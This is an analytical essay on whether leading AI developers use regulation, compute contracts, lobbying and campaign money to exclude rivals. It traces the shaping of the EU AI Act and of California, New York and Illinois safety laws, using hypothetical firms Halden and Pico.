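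However, a contract can shut out competitors without being exclusive. If a supplier can deliver 100,000 chips this year and Halden has reserved 95,000, Pico can buy only 5,000. Halden has a legitimate reason to reserve them, and the supplier may need Halden's commitment to get a bank loan for construction. The contract should be judged mainly by whether the chips would have existed without it. If it paid for a new data centre, it added to the world's supply. If Halden bought existing capacity and left it idle, or barred the supplier from reselling what Halden didn't use, Halden probably wanted to keep the chips from others.

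Akimitsu points out that a higher price for an input such as gallium barely changes the cost of the finished product, so the main danger is losing the supply altogether. But computing power is one of a frontier developer's largest costs, so a competitor that drives up its price can hurt the developer even if some chips are always for sale.

Large companies can also hire away a start-up's staff. *Coopting Disruption* (2024) argues that technology giants fund start-ups that might threaten them, limit their access to resources they need, and buy those that become serious threats. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a start-up with its own large models, and reportedly paid it about $650 million, mainly to license its technology. Inflection stayed in business but switched from its consumer chatbot to business software. Google made a similar deal with Character.AI that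 August.

Nobody offers a safety reason for these deals. They appeal to buyers legally because a buyer that doesn't acquire the company may avoid a merger review. But Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that it could review Microsoft's deal with Inflection as a merger. It then cleared the deal because Inflection had not been a strong competitor. This suggests that such deals can remove an entrant without much harm to competition, at least when the entrant was already struggling. A similar deal with a growing, well-funded company would be more worrying.

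Stopping companies from hiring each other's staff would be worse for entrants than allowing it. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and many future competitors will presumably start the same way. Investors may also be more willing to back a start-up if they can recover some money when it fails, through a deal in which another company hires its staff.

### Copyright and data licences

In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement equaled nearly four months of Anthropic's revenue at its August 2025 rate, but only about eight days of revenue at its rate a year later. Pico, which spends $50 million a year, would need its entire budget for 30 years to pay the same amount.

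But an entrant doesn't have to repeat Anthropic's mistake. The judge had ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train on books it had bought and scanned. Half a million books at $20 each would cost $10 million, plus the scanning. If other courts agree, entrants can get the same books legally for less than 1 per cent of the settlement.

Licences for other material may be harder to afford. Google reportedly pays the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year, and News Corp's agreement with OpenAI could reportedly be worth more than $250 million over five years. These fixed costs would become a serious barrier for small developers if courts required a licence for all training, or if publishers sold exclusive rights.

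A copyright suit can help push a new company out of a market years before a court decides who was right. In 2020 Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal research service Westlaw, sued Ross Intelligence, a rival start-up that used AI, for copying Westlaw's material. Ross announced within months that it would close, blaming the cost of the case. A judge rejected its main fair-use defence in 2025.

The leading AI developers have mostly fought copyright claims, so they probably did not plan to use them against entrants. However, they forbid competitors to train on their models' answers, while arguing that they may themselves train on other people's published work. Paying authors raises developers' costs, but a licence fee that rises with a developer's revenue could spare entrants most of the burden. A large minimum payment would fall hardest on entrants, and a leading developer that lobbied for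 one would give critics much better evidence that it wanted to exclude competitors.

### Export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 extends licensing to data centres outside China, where Chinese companies had been renting the chips they couldn't import. Amodei had called in June for wider and tighter controls and supported two related bills, MATCH and OVERWATCH. He expects AI to become the main source of military and economic power and thinks a country three years behind could be helpless against the leader.

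Export controls provide the clearest evidence that a government measure is holding back the leading firms' competitors. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign computing power, according to The Business Times. The new rule could also delay Z.AI's already late flagship until 2027. Both companies sell cheaper alternatives to American models, so American customers may also lose some bargaining power.

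Entrants outside China might gain. Asian data centres began looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and the rent for an Nvidia B300 chip fell by 7 per cent in November, to $7.19 an hour. Other things could explain the fall, since confidence in AI companies was also dropping. But if the rule contributed, it made computing power cheaper for Pico as well as for Anthropic.

Both military and commercial motives would lead Anthropic to support chip controls, so its support is weak evidence of which motive it has. Its position on imports is better evidence, because a company that mainly wanted protection from competition would want the government to stop American businesses from using Chinese models, and Amodei opposed that in July. The design of the controls also matters, since limits on the largest clusters of chips fit the security argument, while limits that also caught small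 Chinese companies selling customer-service software would mostly protect American sellers.

Washington has considered harsher measures. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction companies that steal American technology through distillation and to put them on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). By mid-October, no Chinese developer of open-weight models had been added to the list over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026).

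Officials can also use export controls against a leading American company. The June order that forced Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was an export control, and it barred even Anthropic's foreign employees from using them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that officials had heard of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but that this method revealed only minor flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. If that is right, the order took one leader's best models off the market for over two weeks while its closest competitor's stayed on sale.

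### Government purchasing

Governments can favour some developers through what they buy. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their products to US federal agencies for $1 for the first year, and Google offered its own for 47 cents. These prices benefit taxpayers, but a start-up that needs revenue can't match them. The offers do little lasting harm to competition if agencies can easily switch suppliers when the price goes up. But if staff have by then built their work around one company's product, a later entrant may have to offer something much better to win the contract.

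Zhou reports that Washington is also using procurement bans to restrict Chinese models. The usual fear is that a foreign company could pass government data to Beijing. That is a good reason to avoid the company's online service, but an agency that runs an open-weight model on its own isolated computers sends no data to anyone. The model could still contain hidden flaws, which is a reason to test it. A ban that treated the online service and the locally run model alike, and allowed no testing, would protect American developers more than the security risk requires.

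## How AI companies influence policymakers

Officials who write export controls, purchasing rules and safety laws for AI need to consult the companies that build it, because those companies usually know most about what it can do. A developer can improve a law by pointing out an unworkable clause or make it worse by talking officials out of a necessary test, and outsiders cannot easily tell which has happened.

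### Two attempts to map the channels

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Kevin Wei and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews with experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, most of them American. They did not approach anyone working for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The experts were given a list of possible channels of influence and said which mattered most in AI policy. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, lobbying and similar advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10, and control of information in 9.

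These numbers show how many experts worried about each channel, not how often it succeeds in influencing policy, and the list probably prompted some of the answers. Most of the experts did not think that industry had captured American AI policy. Only three discussed companies using policy against competitors. One of them doubted that companies were trying to do this, because the companies had not yet made money from their products. That was a fair point in early 2024, but Anthropic now takes in billions of dollars a quarter. Another thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. That is still a good argument about frontier developers, but a poor one about developers of cheaper models.

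The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin used news reports to study how companies capture policymaking. Its taxonomy has 27 mechanisms in five groups: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, pressure on other companies, evasion of the law, and influence over research and public debate. The researchers applied it first to 25 articles they had collected while studying capture, then to 75 Reuters articles from periods around three international AI summits and the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. They found 249 instances of these mechanisms, 170 of them in the Reuters articles. All but 11 of the Reuters articles contained at least one.

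The result is a useful list of tactics, but it doesn't reliably show how common each one is. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the first set of articles and 3 per cent of the second, so how common it seems depends heavily on who chooses the articles. Two people labelled each article separately. They picked exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35, though they later discussed their disagreements and agreed on a final list.

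The taxonomy is also very broad. One of the most common mechanisms was disregarding existing laws, such as those on copyright or privacy. But a company that breaks a law hasn't captured the people who wrote it, unless its influence explains why nobody enforces the law. AIAL doesn't claim that any of these mechanisms changed a policy.

### Setting the agenda

A company can influence a law before anyone drafts it by affecting which problems officials think they have to solve. One expert in Wei and colleagues' study described companies telling policymakers that the United States must avoid regulation to win an AI race with China. The most common arguments in AIAL's 100 articles were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it creates red tape (15). Companies can also draw attention to some uses of AI and away from others. Another expert thought the focus on generated text and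 images had let police and military uses go unnoticed.

Companies also offer officials ready-made solutions. In 2023, Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety rules, and several developers made voluntary commitments to the White House. A legislator who needs a first draft will naturally start from an existing document. If that document describes a test that Halden, the invented market leader, already runs, the law may well require that test rather than a better one. Wei and colleagues add that such voluntary rules can still be beneficial.

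*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that safety technology can serve a similar purpose. The paper borrows law professor Tim Wu's distinction between avoiding an existing law and changing a future one. A messaging company that encrypts its users' messages end to end can't read them, so it has little to hand over when the police ask. Users get real privacy, and the company avoids the cost and trouble of answering the request.

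Their examples of changing a future law include AI evaluations, the tests developers use to look for dangerous abilities. In 2024 Amodei responded to a California bill by arguing that the immaturity of these tests was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". If nobody can yet say what a good test is, voluntary standards, which the companies largely write themselves, look like the sensible choice.

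Yew and Judge don't claim that the technologies fail to protect people. Amodei's argument may also have been correct, since a test that can't detect danger makes a bad legal requirement. A company's actions as the tests improve are better evidence of its motives. Anthropic proposed in 2026 to let governments block releases, which is hard to explain if it had only wanted to delay regulation. OpenAI, however, has retreated from its earlier call for licensing.

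*AI safety and regulatory capture* (Metcalf, 2025) warns that powerful companies could use safety regulations to enrich themselves. Metcalf thinks AI safety is especially vulnerable to this because the subject is highly technical, the stakes are high and a few companies hold much of the power. In surveys, between 62 and 79 per cent of people support regulating AI, so a clause that serves these companies could pass as part of a popular law.

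The high stakes are a good reason to expect AI companies to attempt regulatory capture, but a weaker reason to expect them to succeed, because high stakes also attract journalists, rival companies and other opponents. If companies can invoke safety either to prevent rules or to obtain them, a company's statements about safety are weak evidence of what it wants, and the amendments it proposes are much better evidence.

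### Lobbying

American companies have to report what they spend on federal lobbying every quarter. Issue One, a group that campaigns on money in politics, compiled these figures from the disclosures for April to June 2026:

| Company | Federal lobbying, second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | about $3 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
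| Nvidia | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |

Meta again spent the most on lobbying among the big technology companies in the third quarter, at $5.9 million (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* describes a jump in AI companies' lobbying spending that quarter, as both parties criticised the industry and more regulation became likely.

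The two specialist developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, still spend much less on lobbying than the older companies, but their spending is growing fast. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million, both records at the time, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lobbyists worked on issues including export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards, and met White House officials and members of both houses of Congress.

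Even so, Anthropic's lobbying in the second quarter cost less than $2 for every $10,000 of its revenue. Lobbying is cheap for a company this size, so a small budget doesn't mean little influence. Access to policymakers may matter more than spending. The six companies in the table employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter, more than one for every two members of Congress, according to Fortune (2026). One of the experts in Wei and colleagues' study said that elected officials "kind of have to" meet lobbyists, because refusing looks like a snub. In 2023, 77 per cent of senior European Commission officials' registered meetings on AI were with industry.

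The totals are a poor measure of lobbying on AI policy. Meta also lobbies on privacy, taxes and online safety, and its third-quarter spending had been almost as high a year earlier, at $5.8 million, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* tries to isolate AI and finds that Washington lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, but that figure leaves out lobbying by the companies' own staff.

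Combined lobbying totals for AI companies can mislead, because the companies often want different things. In 2025 OpenAI and Google pushed for a federal measure to stop states from regulating AI, while Anthropic opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. Lobbyists list the bills they worked on in disclosure forms, but don't have to disclose which side they took. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. A company can also stay quiet while its trade association opposes a bill.

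It is even harder to tell whether lobbying worked. Suppose a legislature plans to require a safety test that would cost Halden $30 million a year. Halden spends $2 million on lobbying, and the final law requires a test that costs $20 million a year. The lobbying saved Halden $10 million a year, but anyone looking only at the totals would see more lobbying followed by more regulation, and might conclude that the money was wasted. Companies lobby hardest when they expect a law they dislike, so lobbying and regulation can increase together even when lobbying weakens the rules.

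Proving that Halden's lobbying worked would require knowing what the legislature would have passed without it. Comparing successive drafts helps, especially if the text changes soon after a meeting and the new wording matches what the company asked for. Even then, the legislators may have had other reasons for the change.

### Technical information

Officials also depend on developers for information about AI models. Dickinson argues that agencies turn to the industry they regulate because they lack expertise. Companies can exploit this dependence by withholding information. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it disclosed less than it had about earlier models, and developers often say little about their training data. Developers can also publicise a product's most appealing uses and omit the others.

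Another worry is that companies will overwhelm an agency with more technical material than it can check. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in public comments, which American agencies generally have to invite and consider when they propose a rule. Tran and colleagues collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information, used a language model to find the sources they cited, and compared different kinds of commenters.

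Businesses cited fewer sources than every other group except individuals. In a comment of typical length, a business cited about four sources, compared with nearly ten for a university. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Businesses were no more likely than other organisations to cite their own work, but when they did, 64 per cent of the citations were to papers that had not yet passed peer review, compared with 39 per cent for universities.

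This is good evidence against the idea that companies win by overwhelming regulators with citations. It doesn't show whether they have an information advantage, because a developer can describe its own unpublished test results without citing anything. The study also can't show what companies leave out. Its "business" group includes many kinds of companies, not just AI developers. Trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did.

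Comments may have little effect on federal rules. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis of 854 rules, which found that about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies may discuss a comment mainly to protect the rule in court.

### Staff, research funding and standards

A company that hires a former official gets someone who knows how the government works and whom to call. Cédric O, a former French digital minister known as a critic of the technology industry, later co-founded the AI developer Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would exempt it from requirements in the EU's AI Act. His change of position suggests that his role at Mistral influenced his views, though he may also sincerely want France to have a successful AI company. In Washington, a top aide to Senator Chuck Schumer became a policy executive at Microsoft, which was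 then the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's AI forums.

The experts disagreed about how much this revolving door mattered in 2024. One expected it to matter more once AI laws took effect, because a company's survival might depend on how an agency interpreted a single line of the law. AIAL found ten high-profile cases in its articles. In four of them, officials held a stake in a company while in office, which gave them a much more direct reason to favour it than an old friendship would have.

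Companies also help pay for technically trained staff in Congress. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that this expertise sometimes makes offices less likely to pursue the most extreme regulation. This could mean that the staff favour the industry, or that people who understand a technology write more moderate rules. Comparing them with equally expert, publicly funded staff would help show which.

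Research funding can work without changing anybody's mind. Suppose ten economists study AI licensing, and five of them oppose it. If Halden funds only those five, they can hire assistants, publish more and spend more time in the capital. A legislator might then hear from five opponents of licensing and one supporter, even though the profession is evenly divided and every economist is sincere. (Foundations can do the same for the industry's critics, and several of them fund AIAL.)

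Academics who study large models also need computing power, which they often get from companies. One expert feared that this leads to research that is useful to whoever owns the computers. Another recalled asking a small group of researchers, all very critical of corporate influence, how many had ever had a connection to Google DeepMind, and finding that a large share had. They were evidently still critics, so a connection to a company doesn't show what someone thinks.

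Technical standards can matter as much as the laws that refer to them. A law may require only that developers test their models adequately, and a committee then decides what "adequately" means. Halden can afford to send engineers to the committee's meetings for years, while Pico, the newcomer, may not be able to spare anyone. Some of the experts worried that industry would dominate such committees, and one suggested that companies might be deliberately delaying the committees' work.

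The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that most efforts in the name of AI safety have been voluntary and led by companies. It notes that Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers, worked with the American and British AI safety institutes on standards for evaluating models. But a committee without anyone who had tested a large model would probably write worse standards. Company involvement would be more worrying if the finished standard required a method that only its authors could use, or left out a danger that only their products posed.

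### Campaign spending in 2026

Campaign money can help decide who holds office, while lobbyists have to work with whoever is there. Issue One noticed technology companies getting more involved in elections in 2025. Much of their money goes to super PACs, American political committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

AI companies and their investors funded political groups on both sides of the debate over AI regulation in 2026. Leading the Future, which opposes strict AI rules, started in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First Action supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic gave it $40 million in two donations (Earle, 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations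 in Congress*), about 11 times what the company spent on federal lobbying in the first half of the year.

The two sides opposed each other in a Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress. Candidate Alex Bores had sponsored New York's AI safety law as a member of the state assembly. Groups affiliated with Anthropic mounted a $10 million effort to help him, including $3 million that Public First Action gave to a PAC supporting him. Leading the Future attacked him. Bores lost to another assembly member, Micah Lasher.

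The result alone doesn't show that the industry punished Bores for his law, because he also had millions of dollars behind him and Lasher had advantages unrelated to AI, such as having once worked for the retiring congressman. Polls from before and after the advertisements would be better evidence. Leading the Future may also have been trying to discourage other politicians from sponsoring AI bills. In 2023 Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would support candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who didn't. One of Wei and colleagues' experts said that many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI.

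Some members of Congress suspect that Anthropic's donations are meant to hold back its competitors. The donations alone don't show the motive, because a company that feared its own technology and one that wanted to burden its rivals could both support candidates who favour regulation. The rules those candidates later propose, and who would have to follow them, would be better evidence.

Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against the big technology companies, calls the money they gave to President Trump's political operation "pay-to-play", because his administration dropped or settled major investigations into them. The timing is suspicious, but AIAL notes that the administration has halted or dropped hundreds of cases of alleged corporate wrongdoing, so some of these investigations might have ended anyway. A fair test would compare companies that gave money with similar companies that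 didn't.

The industry did worse in the November elections than in Manhattan. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), the publication Transformer judged that the AI industry's campaign groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups well, but that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. If so, the pro-safety groups' success may partly reflect backing likely winners in a year when Democrats won easily. The groups could still benefit, since new members of Congress are likely to listen to those who supported their campaigns, even if they would have won without the help.

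## What AI companies sought and obtained in particular laws

A company's letters to legislators show what it wants more clearly than its campaign donations or meetings with officials do. For several AI laws, there is a good record of who asked for what and how the text changed, which can be used to test two theories about the leading developers.

If the leading firms are using regulation to keep out competitors, they would support binding rules that burden entrants, and some of those rules would become law. If capture is deregulatory, the leading firms would oppose binding rules or try to weaken them, and the final laws would be weaker than the drafts. A law could partly fit both theories, since a leading firm might first weaken a rule for itself, then support what is left because it still hurts smaller rivals.

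A weaker final text doesn't prove deregulatory capture, because some cuts improve a bill. The best evidence is a legislator's statement that a change was made because a company asked for it.

### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, had no special rules for general-purpose models like the ones behind ChatGPT. In 2022 the member states' governments proposed that such a model should meet many of the requirements for "high-risk" AI, such as hiring software, if customers could use it for those purposes. OpenAI objected in a paper for EU officials that year, which became public in 2023, arguing that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself.

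The EU's 2024 AI Act sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. All of them must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Most must also document how their models work, though developers of open-weight models can skip much of this. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, so its developer must also test it, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft.

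Whether companies weakened these rules depends on which earlier draft the rules are compared with. OpenAI got roughly what it wanted compared with the governments' 2022 text, but it also got duties that the 2021 draft didn't contain. Challengers pushed harder for an exemption than the leading firms did. Mistral lobbied for one, and in November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed leaving these models to codes of conduct. They lost, although smaller models avoided the stricter duties because of the compute threshold.

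One clause does fall harder on entrants. It sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two amounts are equal for a company with €500 million in revenue, but for a company with €50 million, €15 million is 30 per cent of revenue. The EU often sets fines this way, as it did in the GDPR, so leading developers need not have asked for it.

A code of practice published in July 2025 gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it. Meta refused, arguing that the code went further than the Act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signing is weak evidence that a company wants regulation, since the Act's duties apply whether or not it signs.

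That summer, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta asked the EU to pause the Act. More than 40 European companies, including Mistral and Airbus, asked for a two-year pause. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a simplification package, the Digital Omnibus, which would delay the high-risk rules by up to 16 months and extend some of the relief for small firms to slightly larger ones. The proposal left the main duties for general-purpose models in place. This sequence fits deregulatory capture, but the technical standards companies needed to comply were also late, which was a good reason for a delay even without lobbying.

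### California's SB 1047

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, proposed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models write safety plans, test for catastrophic dangers and take reasonable care to prevent them. The state could have sued those who didn't. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) explains that the bill at first set its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute. Critics pointed out that cheaper computing would eventually bring many ordinary developers above it, so legislators added a second condition, that the model cost more than $100 million to train.

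The leading developers mostly opposed the bill. OpenAI (2024) told Wiener that the federal government should regulate frontier models, because the dangers concerned national security and because a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation. It also warned that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave California. Google and Meta objected too, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for a veto (*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047*, 2024).

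In its letter, OpenAI listed three federal bills it supported, which it said would back the government's AI Safety Institute, share research resources and train workers. As described, none would require developers to test their models, so the bills were a poor substitute for the rules OpenAI was asking California to drop. A year earlier, its chief executive had asked Congress to create a licensing agency.

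Elon Musk supported the bill, writing that California "should probably pass" it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024). His company xAI was about a year old and was building models large enough for the bill to cover. He was also in a dispute with OpenAI, so he may have welcomed seeing it regulated. Most of the incumbents opposed the bill, which suggests they did not see it as a way to keep out competitors.

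The investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator opposed the bill, as did many start-up founders, although few start-ups could spend $100 million on training a model. Open-weight developers worried that a court might hold them responsible for what other people did with their models. This problem had little to do with a company's size, since it affected Meta but not a small newcomer with a closed model.

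### What Anthropic asked for and received

Anthropic's position is the best documented. In July 2024, Anthropic (2024) told the legislature that it did not support SB 1047 as written but would if legislators made all the changes it wanted. The main ones were to:

- abolish the planned state agency for frontier models;
- stop the state from suing over a weak safety plan before any harm had occurred, unless a catastrophe was imminent;
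- let courts consider the quality of the plan when deciding whether a developer was liable for a catastrophe;
- give developers 15 days to report an incident, not 72 hours;
- protect fewer whistleblowers, leaving out contractors' employees;
- remove a rule requiring uniform prices for computing power and AI models.

Most of these changes would have made compliance easier for every developer covered by the bill, so they fit deregulatory capture better than the ladder theory. Anthropic also wanted to exempt companies that modify someone else's model, which a company trying to burden smaller competitors would be unlikely to suggest. The exemption would have applied unless the modifying company spent at least $10 million or 10 per cent of the original model's cost, whichever was greater, so the threshold for a $500 million model would have been $50 million.

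Anthropic's request about prices is more suspicious, because uniform prices could have stopped a cloud company from giving a favoured developer a better deal than a newcomer, and Amazon and Google were both investors in Anthropic and suppliers to it. Anthropic argued that the rule had nothing to do with catastrophes and might have unintended effects on the market. The rule might have backfired, since sellers who have to publish one price for everybody have less reason to offer discounts.

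Wiener and his colleagues then amended the bill to remove the new agency and the criminal penalty for lying to the state. They also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with the more familiar duty of "reasonable care", according to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024). They set a fixed $10 million threshold for modified models. Wiener said they had "accepted a number of very reasonable amendments" from Anthropic, Pluribus News reported.

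Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom in August that the amended SB 1047 was about halfway between the original bill and the version Anthropic had proposed, and that its benefits "likely outweigh" its costs. Anthropic still disliked the 72-hour deadline and the whistleblower clause, which legislators had kept. It did not repeat its complaint about uniform prices.

So a leading developer weakened a binding rule. Whether this was capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense depends on whether it left the public worse off. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so an inexperienced agency could force bad ones on the whole industry. This argument is reasonable, and in return Anthropic proposed that developers share liability if a catastrophe happened and their plans had fallen short.

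The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 49 votes to 15, but Newsom vetoed it in September. Newsom's (2024) main stated objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller models might prove just as dangerous. That threshold protected start-ups, and covering smaller models to meet his objection would have burdened entrants much more.

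Newsom's reasons only partly overlapped with OpenAI's. He rejected the idea that California should leave the subject to Washington, but he began his veto message by noting that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The veto gave most of the leading developers what they wanted. Their lobbying may well have contributed, but the message doesn't establish that.

### From the veto to SB 53

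Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and their report in June 2025 favoured making developers disclose more about their safety practices. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047, new state bills focused more on transparency and less on liability. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, made developers publish their safety plans but didn't make them liable for the harm their models caused. He ended one message about it with the words "No liability," according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

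The bill's main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and, together with their affiliates, earn more than $500 million a year. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. A developer that passes the compute threshold but earns less only has to publish a simpler report, notify the state of serious incidents and avoid misleading the public about the risks.

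Legislators weakened even this modest bill before it passed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the cuts made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also let developers withhold from the public their risk assessments of models used only inside the company. Another change raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

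The higher revenue threshold helped entrants, contrary to what the ladder theory predicts. The lower penalty mostly helped the leaders. Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so a fine that small gives a large company almost no financial reason to comply, though it can still embarrass one.

The committee's list shows that opposition weakened the bill, but it doesn't show which opponent asked for each cut. Trade associations led the opposition. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and three others, including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, would oppose it unless legislators amended it further. OpenAI asked Newsom to count companies as compliant if they followed certain federal or European commitments. The September text let the state accept some federal standards in place of its own.

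Anthropic supported SB 53, which closely resembles what the company had requested a year earlier, in a letter of July 2024. The bill gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, but only 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Contractors no longer get whistleblower protection. Developers decide what their published plans contain, and they can redact trade secrets if they keep the full version for five years. Anthropic's letter had asked for all of these provisions except the 24-hour rule.

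The resemblance suggests that Anthropic had influence, but other explanations are possible. The committee linked the reduced whistleblower protection to the bill's opponents, who did not include Anthropic in 2025. The experts' report had also recommended disclosure. California adopted only part of the bargain Anthropic had proposed in 2024. Developers avoided most state enforcement before a catastrophe, but the bill added no liability after one.

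Entrants and their investors were divided. Andreessen Horowitz remained critical of state AI laws, but Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* quotes several start-up founders praising SB 53. They include the heads of Elicit, which makes a research assistant, and Scorecard, which serves companies that build AI agents. Wiener chose these supporters. Their companies use frontier models or sell services to people who do, so they would benefit from knowing more about the models' risks, and they had little to fear from a law that didn't apply to them.

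### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for their frontier models. It barred them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeated violations. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, complained that large fines for technical mistakes could endanger smaller companies. Bores, the bill's sponsor, replied that it didn't apply to small companies.

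Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December, after negotiating changes that made it much more like California's law. The changes set the threshold at $500 million in revenue, reduced the fines to $1 million and $3 million, and removed the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the result, and Amodei has since written that Anthropic helped to pass it. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president later funded the group that attacked Bores, the law's sponsor, when he ran for Congress.

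NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that New York also dropped an audit requirement after months of negotiations with "heavy industry influence". The Springfield Business Journal, however, reports that the law requires one audit, when a developer first becomes large enough to qualify. On either account, New York's law is weaker on audits than the one Illinois adopted next.

The Illinois law, SB 315, covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue and requires an independent audit every year. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call the audits a significant step beyond the laws in California and New York. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. The House passed it unanimously, and five senators voted against it, according to the Daily Herald.

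Of these laws, this one best fits the ladder theory, because two leading developers supported a binding rule that passed. But it exempts entrants, which a company trying to hurt them would not want. The theory works better for a developer that has just crossed the exemption threshold. If an audit costs $2 million a year, that is 0.4 per cent of revenue for a company earning $500 million and about 0.003 per cent for Anthropic. Even the higher share is unlikely to stop a serious competitor.

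Legislators also made the law less burdensome for companies. Some amendments responded to concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the state's emergency agency and Secure AI, a safety group, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. These amendments clarified who could carry out an audit, what it should include and how to protect company secrets. Legislators also ruled out lawsuits by private citizens and delayed audits until 2028. Because several groups asked for changes, it is hard to attribute any particular change to one company.

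TechNet, a trade association, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective" judgements without national standards. Legislators kept the audits, which were TechNet's main concern. TechNet doesn't necessarily speak for every leading developer, and in Illinois two of them took the opposite position.

OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 less than two years earlier. It may have become more worried about its technology, or decided that a third law resembling California's would add little burden. The audits are also less demanding than they sound, because an auditor checks whether a developer follows its own safety plan, and a plan that promises little is easy to follow. Still, OpenAI could have left the opposition to TechNet, as some of its competitors apparently did.

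### The campaign for federal preemption

Companies that dislike state laws can also ask Congress to override them, which is called preemption. In May 2025 the House voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz wanted federal law to override state rules, while Anthropic opposed the ten-year ban. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

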